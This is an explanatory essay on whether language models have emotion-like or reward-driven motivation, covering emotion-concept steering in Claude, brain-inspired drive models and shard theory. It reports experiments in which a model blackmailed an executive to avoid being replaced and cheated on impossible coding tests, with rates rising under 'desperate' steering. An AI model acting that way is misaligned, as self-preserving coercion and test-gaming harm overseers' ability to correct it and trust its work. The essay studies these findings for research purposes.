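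In 2026 Guowei Xu and colleagues described a small set of units that tracked how likely a language model was to solve a problem. Other units, which they named "dopamine neurons", were more active when the result was better than predicted and less active when it was worse. The name fits what the units encode, but not the role dopamine plays in an animal's learning and motivation. The units do not change the model's weights, and nobody has shown that they make a model pursue one goal over another across different tasks. A model may need to estimate value just to predict what comes next in a record of someone's choices.

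### Emotion concepts learned from text

A model that learns from human writing could acquire something like motivation without any reward. The representations of emotion that help it predict text might also influence what it does as an assistant.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. To get one direction per emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed directions along which activations varied strongly in emotionally neutral conversations.

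These directions respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In two prompts that were identical except for the dose, a cheerful user reported taking 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose. The "terrified" direction was more active in later layers for the 8,000-milligram prompt.

To see whether the directions affect choices, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point increase means the model would choose the activity about 77% of the time over one that was equally attractive before steering.

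The directions also influenced serious misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to replace it. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, while steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. On programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. When steered towards "desperate", the model often cheated without any sign of emotion in its text.

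Steering with "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effects did not depend only on whether the emotion was good or bad. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that, without steering, "desperate" was more active on prompts that led to more blackmail, which makes it less likely that the effect was merely an artifact of steering.

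Much of this structure probably came from human text. The directions were active in broadly similar patterns before and after the model was trained as an assistant, though the training made those for gloomy and reflective emotions more active and those for playful emotions less active. Earlier, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) studied how models infer emotions using appraisal theory, a psychological theory that an emotion arises from how someone evaluates an event, for instance whether they think they can control it. Changing a model's representations of such evaluations changed the emotions in its text as the theory suggests.

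Sofroniew and colleagues presume that models learn to represent hunger and fatigue, but note that assistants rarely express these outside role-play. A representation of hunger can help a model predict a starving character's behaviour even though the model itself doesn't need food.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

Someone who gets terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. By contrast, the emotion directions in Claude mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the model uses the same directions for the user, the assistant and fictional characters.

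Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a more lasting signal. They generated conversations in which characters expressed their emotions, hid them or talked about something else, and trained a classifier to identify the underlying emotion from the activations. Its accuracy on held-out examples ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the kind of conversation, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to text with little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the training conversations.

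Despite the failed search, a model might still have a continuing state, stored in a form that a simple classifier misses. A transformer can also use attention to retrieve earlier emotional information when needed, so an assistant could behave consistently throughout a conversation without a constantly active signal. Such retrieval would still differ from hunger, which keeps acting on an animal even when nothing reminds it of food.

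In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think these findings fall short of functional emotions. In their view, an emotion must both interpret a situation and reorganise how the rest of the system works. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action over a sustained period. They do not think emotions require a body or conscious feelings, and they accept that a frightened crowd can have a collective emotion. But they argue that Claude's emotion directions influence its output in much the same way as information in the prompt does.

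Goldenberg and Gross also object that human emotions have variable patterns of brain activity, whereas Claude seems to have one fixed direction for each. This argument is weaker, because Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over 1,200 stories, which would give a single direction however much the individual stories varied. Goldenberg and Gross's demand for evidence of reorganisation is harder to answer. They point out that the structure of the computation is the same for every token, but attention weights change with the activations, so a "fear" direction could in principle narrow what a model attends to. Researchers could test this by steering a model with that direction and measuring how its attention changes.

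In a draft dated a month after Anthropic's paper, Zador and colleagues say more flatly that current AI systems have no functional equivalent of human or animal emotions. Their main reason is that emotions drive learning. A presenter who is corrected in public feels embarrassed and avoids repeating the mistake, while a language model apologises but learns nothing lasting. They are right about that function, since a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed. But Sofroniew and colleagues studied a different function, the influence of emotion concepts on present behaviour, and the evidence for that is strong. The two groups disagree more about which functions something needs to count as an emotion than about the facts.

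Neuroscientists may not learn much from the resemblance either. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* suggests that a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for language models, but describes it as debatable whether their emotional computations can teach us about those in brains.

### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Engineers could also give an AI system drives on purpose. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two parts to work out what this would involve. The learning subsystem, more than 90% of the human brain by volume, includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. It starts with innate learning rules and a general layout but no useful content. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify more directly. It triggers some reactions itself and sends the learning subsystem rewards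 and other training signals.

Byrnes uses a mouse's fear of birds to explain why a brain needs both learned and innate systems. An expanding dark shape overhead often means an attack, so evolution has wired a detector for such shapes to an escape response. The detector can't be in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent a bird. The mouse therefore needs a second, simpler visual system in the brainstem.

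In *New version of "Intro to brain-like-AGI safety"*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the reward function in the brain's steering subsystem. Programmers who built a brain-like AI would have to write its reward function, and if they got it wrong, the AI would be callously indifferent to people. He thinks such a system would need something like curiosity, at least early in training, but could be highly intelligent without social instincts. His evidence includes people he has known who could plan and reason very well but seemed to lack ordinary sympathy.

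In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, Adam Marblestone calls Byrnes's work a remarkable synthesis. Marblestone had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training objectives for different parts of the cortex. But the boundary between learned and innate is open to dispute. In 2017 Michael Arcaro and Margaret Livingstone reported that the visual areas of newborn monkeys already contain orderly maps of the visual field. Byrnes can count these maps as part of the innate layout, but the more the layout includes, the less the cortex learns from scratch. He also admits that nobody knows how to program the drives that would make a brain-like AI care about people.

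Byrnes's model is hard to apply to current systems mainly because they are built differently. In a talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, he said he expected future AI to be brain-like, but that his work might not be so useful if future AI did not use model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system predicts the results of its actions and plans accordingly. Language models can pick up patterns of sympathy or spite from human text, without a reward function that contains either.

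### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory in 2022 from an argument about human values. They held that genes cannot specify a learned concept such as friendship, and that people acquire most of their values through simple innate rewards and learning. For example, a toddler who finds juice rewarding becomes more likely to reach for it when it is visible, and later to plan trips to the fridge. Turner and Pope call each such learned influence on decisions a shard. An adult has many shards, which become active in different situations and compete.

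On this view, people are evidence about what reward training produces. Most people would refuse to spend their lives having their brain's reward system stimulated, because they value their friends and projects. An AI trained by reward might likewise come to value many things connected with its tasks, not only reward.

A 2023 experiment by Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues gives this some support. They studied a network that had learned to guide a simulated mouse through a maze to cheese, which was always near the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. The researchers found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly control where the mouse went by changing the activations of those channels. The network therefore had more than one goal, and at least one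 could be traced to specific parts of the network.

The argument from human values is less secure. Human rewards include innate social drives that developers have not reproduced, so an AI that learned in a similar way could still end up with very different values. People also care about reward itself. Turner concedes that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Shard theory is also generally hard to test, because almost any pattern of behaviour fits some combination of competing shards. The maze experiment avoided this by finding one of the goals inside the network and manipulating it.

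### Which inferences hold

Animal research supports caution about inferring a goal from successful behaviour. Adams and Dickinson's rat experiments and the o3 experiments both show that researchers can learn more by changing the expected outcome and checking whether the behaviour changes too. This lesson comes from psychology and applies to any system that learns, whether or not it contains anything like dopamine.

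Dividing a model's motivation into wanting and liking has less support. Berridge could separate the two in rats because he could measure liking from their facial reactions, independently of whether they sought food. A language model's choices and its statements about enjoyment are both text, and developers train both. If steering changed a model's choices but not its reports of enjoyment, that would show that the two depend on partly different representations, but not that either involves pleasure.

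There is no evidence that current language models have bodily drives. A need such as hunger grows with deprivation, but a deployed model's weights don't change between conversations. When a model blackmails someone to avoid being replaced, it may be following patterns from stories about threatened characters, or treating its own survival as useful for completing its task. Neither explanation requires an animal-like instinct for self-preservation. Byrnes's predictions about innate drives would become relevant if developers built a system whose reward function kept operating while the system acted and learned.
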